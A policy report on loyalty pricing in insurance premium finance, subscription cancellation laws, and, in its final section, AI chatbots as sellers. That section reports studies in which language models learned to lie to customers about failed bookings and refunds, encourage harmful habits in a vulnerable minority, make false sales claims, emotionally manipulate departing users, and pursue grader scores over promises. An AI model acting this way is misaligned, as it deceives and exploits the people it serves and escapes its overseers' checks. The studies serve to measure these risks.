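The duty sets no maximum price, so the FCA cannot identify a breach from the interest rate alone, as it could if it capped interest at 30%. A firm that charges 38% may comply if it can show that its customers cost more to serve or get something extra for their money, while a firm that charges 20% can break the rules if its assessment ignores who its customers are.

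The FCA tested this approach on premium finance, the credit that lets people pay for a year's insurance in monthly instalments. In 2023, customers used it for about 23 million home and motor policies, or 48% of the total. The FCA's *Premium Finance Market Study Update Paper* (2025) gives the example of a £246 home policy that costs £270 if the customer pays monthly, at an annual percentage rate (APR) of 25%.

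Many of these customers know about the charge but can't avoid it. In 2024, 60% of motor customers who paid by instalments, and 41% of those with combined home cover, did so because they couldn't afford to pay all at once. Others may overlook the charge if they pick an annual quote and then decide to pay monthly, because they haven't compared the interest. The FCA found that people who bought through a monthly quote on a comparison website chose one of the two cheapest offers, counting interest, about two-thirds of the time.

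In *Profitability of Premium Finance* (2025), the FCA calculated firms' margins, here meaning the share of premium finance revenue left after costs. The table shows them alongside the average APRs from the final report.

| Type of firm | Average margin, 2018 to 2023 | Margin in 2023 | APR, end of 2022 | APR, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers | 53% | 31% | 19.9% | 16.5% |
| Intermediaries that lend | 36% | 24% | 28.9% | 23.5% |
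| Brokers that use a specialist lender | 38% | 36% | 35.1% | 29.4% |
| Specialist lenders | 24% | 14% | Included in brokers' rates | Included in brokers' rates |

Margins depend heavily on how firms divide shared costs. For intermediaries that lend, the 2023 margin rises from 24% to 42% if the calculation excludes costs they would have paid anyway, such as comparison websites' fees. A high margin doesn't prove that customers overpay in total, because insurers often earn little on the policy and make up for it on extras.

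### Why the FCA rejected a cap

In its final report, the FCA rejected both a cap on APRs and a requirement to offer interest-free instalments. It feared that firms charging less than a cap would raise their rates to match it. Its review offers some support for this, since some firms that had set themselves an APR limit had rates bunched just below it. But the FCA also found that customers on comparison websites respond strongly to the total price. A firm that raised its interest rate to the cap would therefore have to lower its premium or lose sales.

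The FCA argued against compulsory interest-free credit on the grounds that firms would recover the money elsewhere, although American banks showed no sign of doing so after the CARD Act limited their fees. Firms that charged interest earned about £1 billion from premium finance in 2023, equivalent to about £21 for every home and motor policy. If they added £21 to every premium, monthly payers as a group would still gain, because they now pay the whole £1 billion. But the FCA expected costs to rise as annual payers switched to free credit. It also thought firms might refuse credit, or even insurance, to riskier customers, but acknowledged that it hadn't fully tested the effects of a ban on interest.

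The FCA's decision disappointed consumer groups. Fairer Finance, a research and ratings agency, had complained in July 2025 that the regulator was ruling out the remedies that could save low-income households the most. After the final report, Deegan, who directs the consumer campaign Fair By Design, argued in *Why FCA's premium finance probe fell short* that the study had done nothing about past overcharging or the incentives that push costs onto the people least able to pay.

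### What changed without one

The FCA reviewed the fair value assessments of ten firms with high prices. It sent feedback letters to three, asked three for formal assurances, and directly challenged the other four. Some assessments didn't define the product's intended customers. Others compared the firm's prices only with flattering examples, or relied on a profit limit without explaining why that limit was fair.

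Some firms also ignored their own policies. Specialist lenders, for instance, had promised to challenge brokers who charged above a certain APR, but didn't always do so. Lenders have little reason to challenge brokers, who bring them customers and can take their business elsewhere. Brokers keep about two-thirds of the interest as commission. The FCA found that extra approval steps for high rates could become "a box-ticking exercise".

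Average APRs in the FCA's wider sample fell from 23.3% at the end of 2022 to 19.2% in early 2026, saving customers about £8 a year on a typical motor policy and £3 on a home policy. The FCA estimates the total saving at £157 million a year, assuming that firms outside the sample cut their prices as much as those in it. Firms attributed the cuts to lower base rates, a wish to offer better value and the regulator's attention. There was no comparison group to separate these causes.

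At the firms the FCA challenged directly, average APRs fell from 37.6% to 30.5%. The FCA says this larger drop makes it confident it can bring about change with its existing powers. But these firms started from much higher rates. They cut their APRs by 19%, compared with 18% for the whole sample, so the challenge may have added little to a fall that was happening anyway. They also still charged far more than average.

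### Whether profit moved there after the renewal ban

The FCA found that premium finance revenue per interest-bearing policy was broadly stable from 2018 to 2022 and rose only in 2023. Lenders' margins fell in 2022 and 2023, and brokers' margins hardly changed. Revenue and margins should have risen in 2022 if insurers that could no longer raise prices for loyal customers had instead, on a large scale, charged more to customers who paid monthly through premium finance.

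Data from the evaluation of the ban are consistent with this. Chan and colleagues report that the average cost of financing a home policy fell from £6.15 in 2019–2021 to £4.86 afterwards. The average for motor insurance rose from £24.53 to £27.66, but premiums also rose, so financing stayed at about 5.5% of the total price.

The evidence shows no clear shift of profit into premium finance, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. Lenders' funding costs grew by 29% a year between 2018 and 2023, and firms might have cut their interest rates, or raised them by less, if the ban had not reduced their renewal profits. The averages could also hide increases at particular firms.

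An insurer would also find it hard to recreate a loyalty penalty this way, because most firms currently charge all customers of a brand or product the same rate. That could change. Some insurers told the FCA they were considering varying the rate by individual characteristics such as credit risk.

### What each rule asks of a regulator

If a regulator suspects an insurer of charging loyal customers too much, the rule in force determines what evidence the regulator needs and how the insurer could most easily get around it.

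| Rule | What the regulator must prove | Where it can look | Easiest substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tenure in the model | The model used tenure | List of variables | Age, payment method or number of policies |
| No pricing by willingness to pay | Predicted loyalty, rather than risk or cost, raised the price | Filings, models and emails | High risk estimates for groups that rarely compare prices |
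| Fair value | The price is unreasonable for the benefits, or the assessment is inadequate | Assessments, prices and margins | A more persuasive justification |
| Limit on renewal prices | The renewal price exceeds the equivalent new business price | Two prices | A new brand or a cheaper tier |

The ban on pricing by tenure is the easiest rule to check, but also the easiest to get round. The fair value duty applies most broadly, since an insurer that moves its profit from renewals to interest or fees must still justify the new charge. But it relies on the regulator to challenge weak justifications one firm at a time.

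### The dispute over enforcement

On 23 September 2025, the consumer organisation Which? accused the FCA of failing to enforce its rules on insurers. It did so in a super-complaint, a formal procedure that lets approved consumer bodies raise problems across a whole market. The complaint covered home and travel insurance claims, where an insurer can save money even if its prices are fair. Which? said that insurers handled claims badly and sold policies that people didn't understand.

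Which? noted that the FCA had published few enforcement cases or challenges to unfair contract terms. Which? also hired a barrister, who examined documents from five home insurers and four travel insurers and concluded that some terms didn't meet legal requirements.

The FCA rejected the charge in its *Response to Which?’s super‑complaint on addressing poor consumer outcomes* (2025), saying that confidentiality laws keep most of its enforcement work private and that it can often correct firms without formal enforcement powers. Since January 2022, it had written to 32 insurance firms about unfair terms, which led to changes in 40 terms and more than £11 million in redress. Since July 2025, it had opened two enforcement investigations and ordered independent reviews of three firms' claims handling. It also said that the barrister's sample was small and that the wording of a policy doesn't show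 how an insurer applies it.

Which? asked the FCA to open a full market study. The FCA refused and chose narrower research into how sales processes affect claims. It agreed that firms must do more to meet the Consumer Duty's standards.

The FCA's figures show that it acts, but outsiders can't judge whether it acts often enough without knowing how many firms break the rules. Claims data might help. In 2024, insurers accepted 99% of motor claims but only 63% of buildings claims. However, the FCA's definition of a claim includes any loss a customer reports, even if the policy doesn't cover it, and firms record these cases inconsistently. Home insurers' acceptance rates ranged from about 50% to nearly 100%, and the FCA has made some firms correct their figures.

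## Rules that make cancelling easier

Subscription laws mostly regulate how customers cancel, rather than what they pay. How a law defines easy cancellation matters a lot, because a firm that A/B-tests its cancellation page to keep subscribers will tend to adopt any obstacle the definition allows.

### Ways to define an easy exit

A law can require a feature, such as a button marked "Cancel". An inspector can check for the button in a minute, but a firm can add one and keep the obstacles behind it. The streaming service in the earlier A/B-testing example could keep most of its five extra steps this way.

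A relative standard requires cancelling to be as easy as joining. A firm that wants a password check or an extra screen in its cancellation process must add one to sign-up too, where it would lose sales. But ease is hard to measure. Both processes might take four clicks, yet cancelling would still be harder if it used faint grey links where sign-up used bright buttons.

An outcome-based rule would limit how many people pay for something they don't want. For example, a regulator could survey a random sample of a firm's paying customers and require that no more than 2% of them had meant to cancel. None of the laws below works this way. Several use a general word such as "simple" or "straightforward" and leave regulators and courts to interpret it.

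| Law | What it requires for leaving | Type of standard |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2022 | A cancellation button and a confirmation page | Feature |
| EU, June 2026 | An online withdrawal function, for cooling-off rights only | Feature |
| FTC rule of 2024, never in force | At least as easy as joining | Relative |
| New York State and New York City | As easy to use as sign-up, through the same channels | Relative |
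| US federal law on online sales, 2010 | A simple way to stop charges | General |
| UK, due January 2027 | Straightforward, and online for people who joined online | General, with one feature |
| Louisiana, January 2027 | Easy to use and not unreasonably burdensome | General |

### The American rule that never took effect

The FTC finalised its click-to-cancel rule in October 2024. The rule would have required sellers to disclose the main terms before billing, get separate consent to the recurring charge, and make cancelling at least as simple as joining (Dreyer and Slawe, 2026, *New York City’s Click-to-Cancel Rule*).

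The rule was due to take effect on 14 July 2025, but the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck it down six days earlier. Gorman (2025), in *Eighth Circuit Vacates the FTC's Click to Cancel Rule*, explains that the court found a "fatal" procedural error because the FTC had not done a preliminary analysis of the rule's costs, benefits and alternatives. The FTC must do this for any rule that would affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. It had expected a smaller effect, but a judge at its own hearing disagreed. The appeals court did not decide whether the FTC could require cancelling to be as easy as joining.

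The ruling brought back the FTC's original 1973 rule. According to Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding* (2026), that rule covers only prenotification plans, such as book clubs that announce each month's book and send it unless the member refuses.

The FTC started again in March 2026 by asking for public comments, including on whether a new rule is necessary. It did not include any draft text. Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026) summarises the questions. Comments were due by 13 April, and Covington's *FTC Launches New Rulemaking on the Negative Option Rule* (2026) notes that the FTC could then propose a rule or take no further action. By September it had announced neither a replacement rule nor a timetable.

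The FTC can still sue individual firms. According to Cooley's *FTC Issues New Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Negative Option Marketing* (2026), the FTC's recent cases have centred on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, the 2010 law behind its case against Amazon. The Act requires online sellers to disclose their terms, obtain informed consent and provide a simple way to stop recurring charges. Because "simple" is vague, the FTC has to argue in each case that the firm's cancellation process doesn't qualify. Amazon settled before the verdict, so the jury never decided whether a process of at least six clicks was simple.

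### State and city laws

About 30 states have their own laws on automatic renewal or cancellation. California's law, under a provision added in 2017, requires firms to let people who subscribed online cancel online.

New York City's rule, the first by an American city, took effect on 1 October 2026. It adopts the state's relative standard and also bans specific obstacles, such as hiding the instructions, hanging up on customers and delaying their requests. A firm that breaks the rule must refund any charges made after the customer first tried to cancel, and pay a penalty that starts at $525 and rises to $3,500 for a third violation.

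The city's refunds therefore help people who tried to cancel, but its reminders don't reach many of those who forgot to. Firms have to remind customers before a free trial becomes a paid plan only if the trial lasts more than a month, and before a renewal only if the first paid term was at least a year. Someone who takes a two-week trial and then pays monthly may never get a reminder.

Louisiana's "Click to Cancel Act", which takes effect in January 2027, lets firms offer cancellation by phone or another common method instead of online. Firms can avoid a penalty by correcting a violation within 30 days of a warning from the state's attorney general (Kelley Drye's *Summer 2026 Autorenewal Roundup* (2026)).

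### Britain's subscription regime

Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 combines a rule that makes cancelling easier with reminders and refunds. The law firm TLT reported in *DMCC Act subscription contracts rules* that the government had planned to bring these rules into force in spring 2026 but would probably wait until at least the autumn. In April 2026 ministers announced a spring 2027 start, which they later brought forward to January 2027.

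The detailed rules were not yet final in early December 2026. The draft *Consumer Subscription Contracts (Cancellation and Information) Regulations 2026* gives a start date of 1 January 2027, but both Houses of Parliament still had to approve it. On 5 December, *UK subscription rules January 2027*, a guide from the private tracking service Subscription Compass, still described the rules as subject to that approval.

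Under the Act, customers must be able to cancel straightforwardly, without steps that are "not reasonably necessary" (DWF's *Subscription contracts preparing for change in 2026*). If they joined online, they must be able to cancel online. Firms may still make offers or ask for feedback, as long as this doesn't obstruct or delay cancellation. The government also plans to ban contract terms that have "the purpose or effect" of making it disproportionately difficult to cancel automatic renewal, such as a term that allows cancellation only between 30 and 60 days before renewal. A regulator could act on the effect of such a term without proving what the firm intended.

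Firms must remind subscribers roughly every six months that they are paying, and send an extra, earlier reminder before a renewal of 12 months or more (Subscription Compass' *Subscription renewal reminder rules in the UK* (2026)). Customers can cancel without penalty within 14 days of first signing up, and again within 14 days of a trial becoming a paid plan or a contract renewing for a year or more. If a £120 annual plan renews and the customer notices the charge ten days later, they can cancel, pay about £3 for the ten days and get the other £117 back.

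The government also intends to provide refunds when a firm breaks some of these duties, such as by not sending a reminder. If the customer becomes liable for a payment as a result, the law will presume that the firm owes them everything they paid from the breach until they cancelled, subject to safeguards for the firm. Unlike New York City's refunds, these can compensate someone who never tried to leave.

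The regime covers only new contracts, which is its biggest gap. Britons already have about 155 million subscriptions, according to the UK government's *Government response to consultation on the implementation of the new subscription contracts* (2026), and people who forgot about a subscription years ago won't get the new reminders. The Act also excludes insurance, other financial services, telecoms and utilities, which mostly have their own regulators and rules, such as the FCA's rules on automatic insurance renewal.

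UK consumers spend an estimated £1.6 billion a year on 9.7 million unwanted subscriptions. The government attributes 3.6 million of these to free or discounted trials that became paid plans. It forecasts that the new regime will benefit consumers by £400 million a year. If all of that came from people leaving unwanted subscriptions, at £14 a month each, the 9.7 million contracts would end about three months sooner on average, and most of the unwanted spending would continue.

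### Germany's button and the EU's withdrawal function

Since July 2022, firms that sell subscriptions to German consumers online have had to put a cancellation button on their websites. *Staying at the Roach Motel* (Sheil, Acar and colleagues, 2023) explains that the button leads to a page where customers identify themselves and the contract, then click a second button to cancel. The firm must immediately confirm the cancellation by email. Because the law specifies what happens after the first click, firms have less room to add screens.

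Many firms didn't comply at first. In 2022, the Federation of German Consumer Organisations checked about 840 websites and found that 349 of them, or 42%, had no cancellation button. Another 65 had hidden the button, and 38 had labelled it wrongly. These figures are from the law's first months and may be out of date.

The EU's withdrawal function looks similar, but it only helps consumers who change their minds soon after buying. Since 19 June 2026, firms that sell to consumers online have had to provide a clearly labelled function for using the right to withdraw, which usually lasts 14 days from the purchase. Someone who notices an unwanted subscription in its fourth month can't use it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that consumers don't get a second right of withdrawal when a free trial turns into a paid plan, as long as the seller made the later price clear at the start.

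### What researchers have measured

There is little evidence about the effects of these laws. Nobody appears to have published a study that compares cancellations, prices or sign-ups before and after one of them took effect. The closest evidence is about what firms build under different laws.

In January and February 2023, Sheil and colleagues posed as customers in five places and took out 67 subscriptions to 34 news sites. They then cancelled every subscription and counted the clicks. The table shows the average number of clicks for sites in each customer's own country, leaving out the few that required a phone call to cancel.

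| Customer's location | Clicks to join | Clicks to cancel | Sites that made an offer to stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 4.1 | 5.1 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 3.0 | 4.9 | 56% |
| England | 3.3 | 5.4 | 50% |
| California | 3.5 | 5.7 | 78% |
| Texas | 3.5 | 6.0 | 78% |

California and Texas make the best comparison because the researchers used the same nine American sites in both. Texas had no law on subscriptions. The Wall Street Journal let its Californian customer cancel online in five clicks but required its Texan customer to phone. Substack, a newsletter service, required three clicks in California and five in Texas. The other seven sites required the same number of clicks in both states, including Bloomberg, which made customers go through a chatbot and click ten times.

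California's law therefore probably led one large newspaper to let subscribers cancel online, but it didn't make cancelling as easy as joining. Germany had the smallest gap between joining and cancelling, partly because joining took more clicks there. Dutch sites needed slightly fewer clicks to cancel than German ones, even though the Netherlands had no law requiring a cancel button. Only three of the eight German sites let customers finish cancelling with one more click after pressing the button.

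These samples are small, and clicks are a rough measure of difficulty. The data also don't show how many people cancelled. Having to phone may stop far more people than a few extra clicks, especially if they are ill or can't hear well. Sheil and colleagues cite a 2017 British survey in which people with mental health problems were three times more likely to avoid cancelling if they had to phone.

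Nguyen's model predicts that firms will offer shorter free trials when cancelling is easier. The subscription price could rise or fall, depending on how strongly it affects demand from willing subscribers. But the model treats easier cancellation as a reduction in the effort it takes to be attentive. That describes a reminder better than a cancel button, which only helps customers who remember to look for it.

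### Trying to leave and forgetting to

How much an easier exit saves a customer depends on how often they remember to cancel.

Suppose someone no longer wants a £10-a-month service. Before each payment, they have some chance of remembering to cancel. If they remember but can't complete the cancellation process, they don't try again until they next remember. The table shows how much they pay on average before they manage to cancel.

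| Chance of remembering before each payment | Half of attempts fail | Every attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | £10 | £0 |
| 36% | £46 | £18 |
| 18% | £101 | £46 |
| 0% | Never gets out | Never gets out |

The 18% row uses the average level of attention that Einav and colleagues estimated from American card records. For such a customer, an easy exit cuts the cost by more than half, but the remaining £46 is due entirely to forgetting, and no improvement to the page can reduce it. (The card data can't separate forgetting from failed attempts, so true attention may be higher than 18%.)

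Reminders and easy cancellation work best together, and Britain's regime combines them. If reminders doubled the chance of remembering from 18% to 36%, the cost would fall from £101 to £46 with the difficult cancellation process and to £18 with the easy one. Doubling is an optimistic assumption, because in the FCA's trial of insurance letters, even the best version raised switching and negotiating by only a few percentage points.

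Easy cancellation can also give firms more reason to exploit customers' forgetfulness. A firm that can no longer delay people on the cancellation page can still test which reminder emails lead to the fewest cancellations. Britain's planned rules would limit this by requiring a reminder's purpose to be immediately apparent to the customer.

### Objections from business

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Case for Limits on Subscription Regulation* (2026) argues that simplicity is subjective, so a firm acting in good faith could break a rule that cancelling must be "at least as simple" as joining. This is a fair criticism of relative and general standards. A prescribed button is clearer but easier to undermine. New York City's list of banned obstacles and the guidance that Britain plans to publish reduce the uncertainty while keeping the broader standard.

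Firms also object to the cost. American companies have to follow dozens of differing state laws. New York State, for instance, requires some renewal notices 15 to 45 days before the cancellation deadline, and Florida requires them 30 to 60 days before. A single national rule would reduce this burden, so the loss of the FTC's rule has drawbacks as well as benefits for business. In Britain, firms said that calculating partial refunds would be complex and expensive. The government replied that existing law already required them to do this for services.

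Another cost is lost revenue. The law firm Slaughter and May warns that subscription income may become less "sticky". Some of that income comes from people who no longer want the service, and the law is meant to end those payments. Firms could recover part of the lost income by charging willing subscribers more, but they could also gain customers who had stayed away for fear of being trapped. A reminder or an automatic end date would do more than an easier exit to reassure people who expect to forget to cancel, like many readers in Miller and colleagues' newspaper experiment.

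British firms warned of "binge and cancel", in which a customer watches a lot in a few days and then claims most of the fee back. The government let sellers of digital content keep their existing protection at sign-up, when customers can agree to give up their cooling-off right in return for immediate access. It kept refunds after a renewal because it was not persuaded that the risk at that point was substantial. Museums and heritage charities worried that people would visit several sites and then cancel, and the government agreed to exclude their memberships.

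Opponents of one-click cancellation also argue that people will cancel by accident, or without realising what they will lose. Christopher Mufarrige, who directs consumer protection at the FTC, has said that automatic renewal lowers transaction costs and ensures "uninterrupted service" (Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Seeks Comment on Potential Updates to Negative Option Rule* (2026)). But a single confirmation screen, like Germany's, prevents most accidental cancellations, and a confirmation email alerts people to the rest. Someone who cancels a streaming service by mistake will notice when they next try to watch something and can usually rejoin in minutes, whereas an unwanted subscription can go unnoticed for years. The argument is stronger for services that people rely on but don't use every day. New York City exempts licensed burglar-alarm companies from its rule, and Britain's subscription rules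 don't cover insurance.

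## Language models as sellers and as shoppers

A chatbot that handles cancellations can give each customer a different conversation, whereas a cancel button takes every customer to the same page. The chatbot runs on a language model, which is software trained on huge amounts of text to write replies. A firm can train or instruct the model to raise sales, approval or retention, so it can act as an optimiser, like a pricing program.

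An A/B test can only choose between versions that someone has already designed, but a language model handling a cancellation chat can write new replies and adapt them to what the customer says. It might offer a discount to someone who mentions losing their job, and add an extra step for someone who says the website is confusing. An inspector can't detect this by counting clicks, as the FTC did with Amazon Prime, because the next customer will see different replies. The inspector would need to compare the firm's transcripts from a large number of customers.

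### Training on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a chatbot learns from its users' ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that was already mostly well behaved because of earlier safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers trained the chatbot to write more like its best-rated conversations and less like its worst-rated ones.

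In one task, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the error. After training, it told them that the booking had gone through, or tried to discourage them from travelling by mentioning the weather.

In another task, users talked to the chatbot as a therapist about harmful habits, and some rated it highly for encouraging those habits. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving sensible advice to everyone else. Encouraging everyone would have lost the approval of the other 98%, but the users' descriptions held clues to which group they belonged to, so the chatbot could earn high ratings from both. The renewal-pricing program in the earlier example used tenure the same way, to find customers who would accept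 a larger increase.

Adding standard safety data to the training mix, even up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful advice, though it improved the chatbot's scores on public tests for flattery and toxic language. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked somewhat better. But in the booking task, the chatbot trained on filtered data stopped inventing bookings and talked people out of travelling, which is harder to detect.

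The researchers built the weakness into their simulated users, so the experiment can't show how many real people reward bad advice. It does suggest that a firm could train a chatbot to exploit a small minority without noticing, because average ratings would rise and most conversations would look fine.

### Training on sales

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Llama and Qwen, to write sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon. Each model wrote two pitches per product, and 20 simulated customers chose between them. In the simpler training method, the model learned to imitate the winning pitches. In the other, it also learned to predict the customers' reasons. Another model then checked new pitches against the product descriptions for misrepresentation.

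| Model and training | Contests won against the untrained model | Pitches with misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | – | 2.28% |
| Llama, winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.41% |
| Llama, winning pitches and reasons | 55.9% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, untrained | – | 0.91% |
| Qwen, winning pitches | 50.1% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, winning pitches and reasons | 50.5% | 1.27% |

In one example, the untrained model didn't say what a watch case was made of. After training, it advertised "soft and flexible silicone", which the product description didn't mention. The models made such claims even though the researchers had instructed them to stay truthful.

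El and Zou's abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of the training. The 14.0% rise amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand. Qwen's results also fit poorly with the idea that models trade honesty for sales, since its misrepresentation rose by as much as 57% while it won hardly any more contests. Training on sales may therefore produce false claims that don't help the seller.

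The researchers also showed people pairs of pitches, one from the untrained Llama and one from the version that had learned the customers' reasons, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). They didn't actually buy anything, but their answers suggest that tactics learned on simulated customers can work on real ones.

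### Objectives given in words

A firm can also give a language model its objective in an instruction, without further training. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models as customer-service agents in eight settings, including subscription cancellation. The researchers first asked each model a neutral question to check that it knew what the customer was owed. They then gave it a business goal that favoured refusing the customer, without telling it to lie. Another model played the customer, who could look up the policy.

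Across the 18 models, the agents made false claims in about a quarter of these conversations. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 almost never did, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in more than half. When the researchers told the models to deny the claim and invent a reason, the average rose to about 69%.

The researchers also varied how much the customer trusted the agent at the start. The 11 models that lied most made false claims to trusting and suspicious customers equally often, in about 38% of conversations. But the lies succeeded 58% of the time with trusting customers and only 18% with suspicious ones, who were more likely to check the policy. Trusting customers lost out to a lie in roughly 22% of conversations and suspicious ones in 7%, so an agent can harm inattentive people most without singling them out.

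Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrow task, gave more reassuring results than the sales experiment. Rewarding a few of the models for outcomes that favoured the company did not significantly increase their lying, and training them towards honesty reduced it. The experiments were small, so larger commercial training runs might turn out differently.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) cautions that a model that deceives without being told to may be repeating tactics from its training text or its prompt. The customer loses just as much wherever the tactic came from. But the source affects how far anyone intended the result, since a firm that supplies the tactic in a prompt has done more than set the model a target.

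Instructions also affect the web pages that language models write. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Deception at Scale*, asked four models from 2025 to write 1,080 parts of shopping websites, such as search boxes, shopping carts and cancellation pages. Four designers found at least one dark pattern in 55.8% of them. Compared with giving no goal, asking the models to pursue business goals such as maximising sales raised the share by 15.8 percentage points, and asking them to put users first lowered it by 5.8 points. These figures imply rates of about 68% with business goals, 52% with no goal and 47% with users first.

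Membership cancellation was among the worst categories. One page stressed the benefits the customer would lose, like the first screen the imaginary streaming service added. A firm that A/B-tests pages from a language model could therefore end up with a manipulative design that no employee had thought of. The researchers defined manipulative design broadly, though. They counted a sign-up form that didn't explain how the firm would use people's details, and a shopping cart with no way to remove items, which could be unfinished work. They also didn't test whether the designs changed what customers did.

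### Learning what the grader rewards

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning, using an automated grader to score their answers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that such training teaches a model to pursue high scores from the grader instead of what its developers want. The two goals are hard to tell apart because a model with either one behaves the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

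To separate the influence of the grader from that of OpenAI's leadership, the researchers gave two copies of the same model different beliefs by training them on invented documents. One copy's documents indicated that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents indicated the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to choose between finishing the work and keeping a promise to a supervisor.

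Højmark and colleagues ran this test on two versions of OpenAI's o3 model, from earlier and later in the same training run. The earlier version broke its promise 40% of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% if it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For the later version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap between the two conditions grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

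Neither version had been through safety training, and the task had nothing to do with selling. But a sales chatbot with the same tendency might give more weight to how it predicts the firm will score it than to its written instructions. If it had learned that preventing cancellations raises its score, instructing it to let customers cancel freely might not be enough. It might also behave well during an inspection because it predicted that the inspectors would reward good behaviour.

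### Companion apps and goodbyes

The clearest evidence from products on sale comes from companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners. Most earn money from subscriptions, extras or advertising, so they gain when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what these apps do when a user says goodbye. Users said goodbye in between 12% and 23% of the conversations recorded from three chatbots, giving the app a clear signal that they were about to leave.

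The researchers said goodbye 200 times to each of six popular chatbot apps, with GPT-4o writing most of the user's side of the conversation. At five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used emotional manipulation, such as suggesting that the user was leaving too soon or that the chatbot would suffer. The rate ranged from 13.5% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being and had no advertising or paid extras, never did this. This suggests that the business model matters, although the apps also differ in other ways. It is unclear from the audit whether the companies wrote these tactics into their instructions, trained for engagement, or used models that had picked up the tactics from fiction.

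De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on 1,161 American adults. Each chatted for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot built for the study and said goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six replies, after which the participant could leave or carry on.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell them | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
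| Pretends to grab their arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Complains that they haven't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Asks if they are leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Says it needs them | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

People stayed out of curiosity or to object, and enjoyment did not explain the extra time. In three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the participant said again that they wanted to go. An optimiser that measured only time or messages would count those conversations as successes, as Bing's metrics did when a bug gave people bad search results. In a further experiment, manipulative replies made people more inclined to stop using the app, so a firm that measured retention over months might drop the tactics that anger people most but keep those that work without anyone minding.

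Two smaller studies looked more closely at real use. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), 16 young adults who had dated an AI companion kept diaries and shared parts of their chats. Their companions coaxed them to keep talking, acted jealous and pressed for more intimacy than some of them wanted. The study can't show how common this is, because it had so few participants and some had already posted about their experiences. For *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues installed five popular companion apps, bought subscriptions and went through the steps to cancel them. They found that all five had dark patterns aimed at increasing spending and engagement, including a total of 87 cases of misleading, hidden or delayed information. A companion app can therefore combine manipulative conversation with the older kind of manipulative page.

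### What a shopping agent could change

Customers can use language models too. An agent that read every renewal letter, compared prices and cancelled unused services would remove the inattention that firms profit from. In the two-year insurance example, if all 600 inattentive customers had such an agent, the insurer could no longer charge them £320 at renewal, and everyone would pay £200 each year. If only some had one, the rest would pay more than before, as they did when some customers learned to shop around.

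Even perfectly attentive buyers might not bring prices down to cost. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) simulated sellers of identical products whose customers all buy from the cheapest seller. Some language models could keep prices well above cost when they set a new price every period and saw the full history of their rival's prices. Models that updated their prices less often, using a summary of their own profits, moved towards competitive prices.

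### How sellers and platforms can steer an agent

Shopping agents have weaknesses too. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) describes two tests of real models in artificial marketplaces. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 picked a product from the top half of the list 77% of the time. In the other, agents favoured the first offer to arrive so strongly that replying quickly gave sellers 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality did.

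Affonso then simulated how firms might exploit such habits. Six sellers decided how much to pay for a prominent position and how heavily to tailor their descriptions to the agent. A platform decided how much weight to give quality and payment when ranking products, and whether to add badges or decoys. The sellers and the platform learned by trial and error, using Q-learning. Consumer surplus, defined here as a product's quality minus its price, was 37.1% lower than in a market with honest descriptions and ranking by quality.

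The platform's choices mattered most. When the platform learned and the sellers didn't, consumers lost 27.0%. Consumers gained 9.6% when the sellers learned but the platform kept ranking by quality, because the better sellers had more to spend on their descriptions.

Affonso also switched the agent's four biases on and off in every combination. Position bias alone caused a 29.4% loss to consumers, 79% of the 37.1% loss with all four biases on. But the simulated agent was a formula, and Affonso set its position bias to match the earlier tests. The formula adds 1.30 to a product's score for being listed first, while the best product beats the worst by only about 0.05 on quality and price. With no other biases, the agent would choose the worst product, if listed first, about three and a half times as often as the best product listed fourth.

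The 79% therefore depends heavily on how biased the agents were in 2025, and newer agents may be more or less biased. Badges alone cost consumers 22.1%, so the effects overlap, and eliminating position bias would not necessarily remove 79% of the harm.

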